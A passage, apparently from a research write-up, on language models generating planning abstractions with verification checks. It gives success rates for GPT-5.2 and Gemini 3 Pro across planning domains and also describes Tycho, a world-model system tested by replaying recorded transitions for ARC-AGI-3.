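2. The solution works for the abstract version of each training problem.
3. Each abstract step corresponds to a real action.
4. The resulting real plan reaches the goal.

If a check fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to ten times. This resembles refinement by counterexample, except that the language model determines how the abstraction changes. The table shows the share of ten new problems solved, averaged over four runs.

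| Domain | GPT-5.2, no checks | GPT-5.2, with checks | Gemini 3 Pro, no checks | Gemini 3 Pro, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering newspapers | 70% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Stacking by weight | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carrying balls | 0% | 85% | 0% | 30% |
| Lifts and passengers | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Ferrying cars | 15% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Spanners in a corridor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
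| Hiking through a forest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first check found the most errors, which means the models often wrote abstract problems with no solution. The fourth check found none. Every plan that passed the first three checks reached the goal on the training problems, but this is not guaranteed for new problems.

The two complete failures had different causes. A hiker needs to know the distance to the goal, but the feature language that Cui and colleagues used can't express distance. In the spanner problems, a worker walks along a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. GPT-5.2 often treated the connections as two-way, which hid a dead end, because a worker who walks past a spanner can't go back for it. The abstraction also used one action for walking to the next spanner, which may take several real steps, but the method allows only one real step per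 abstract action.

Tycho is a system for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It writes its model of a game as an executable program and tests it by replaying recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The model is wrong if it predicts a different next state from the one recorded. Replaying can also expose a missing variable. If two recordings have the same described state and action but different next states, no deterministic program that reads only that state and action can reproduce both. The blocks model without "in gripper" would fail this way if the recordings included "place at 2" with both a full and an empty gripper. But if the robot always picked up the block first, the incomplete model would reproduce every recording.
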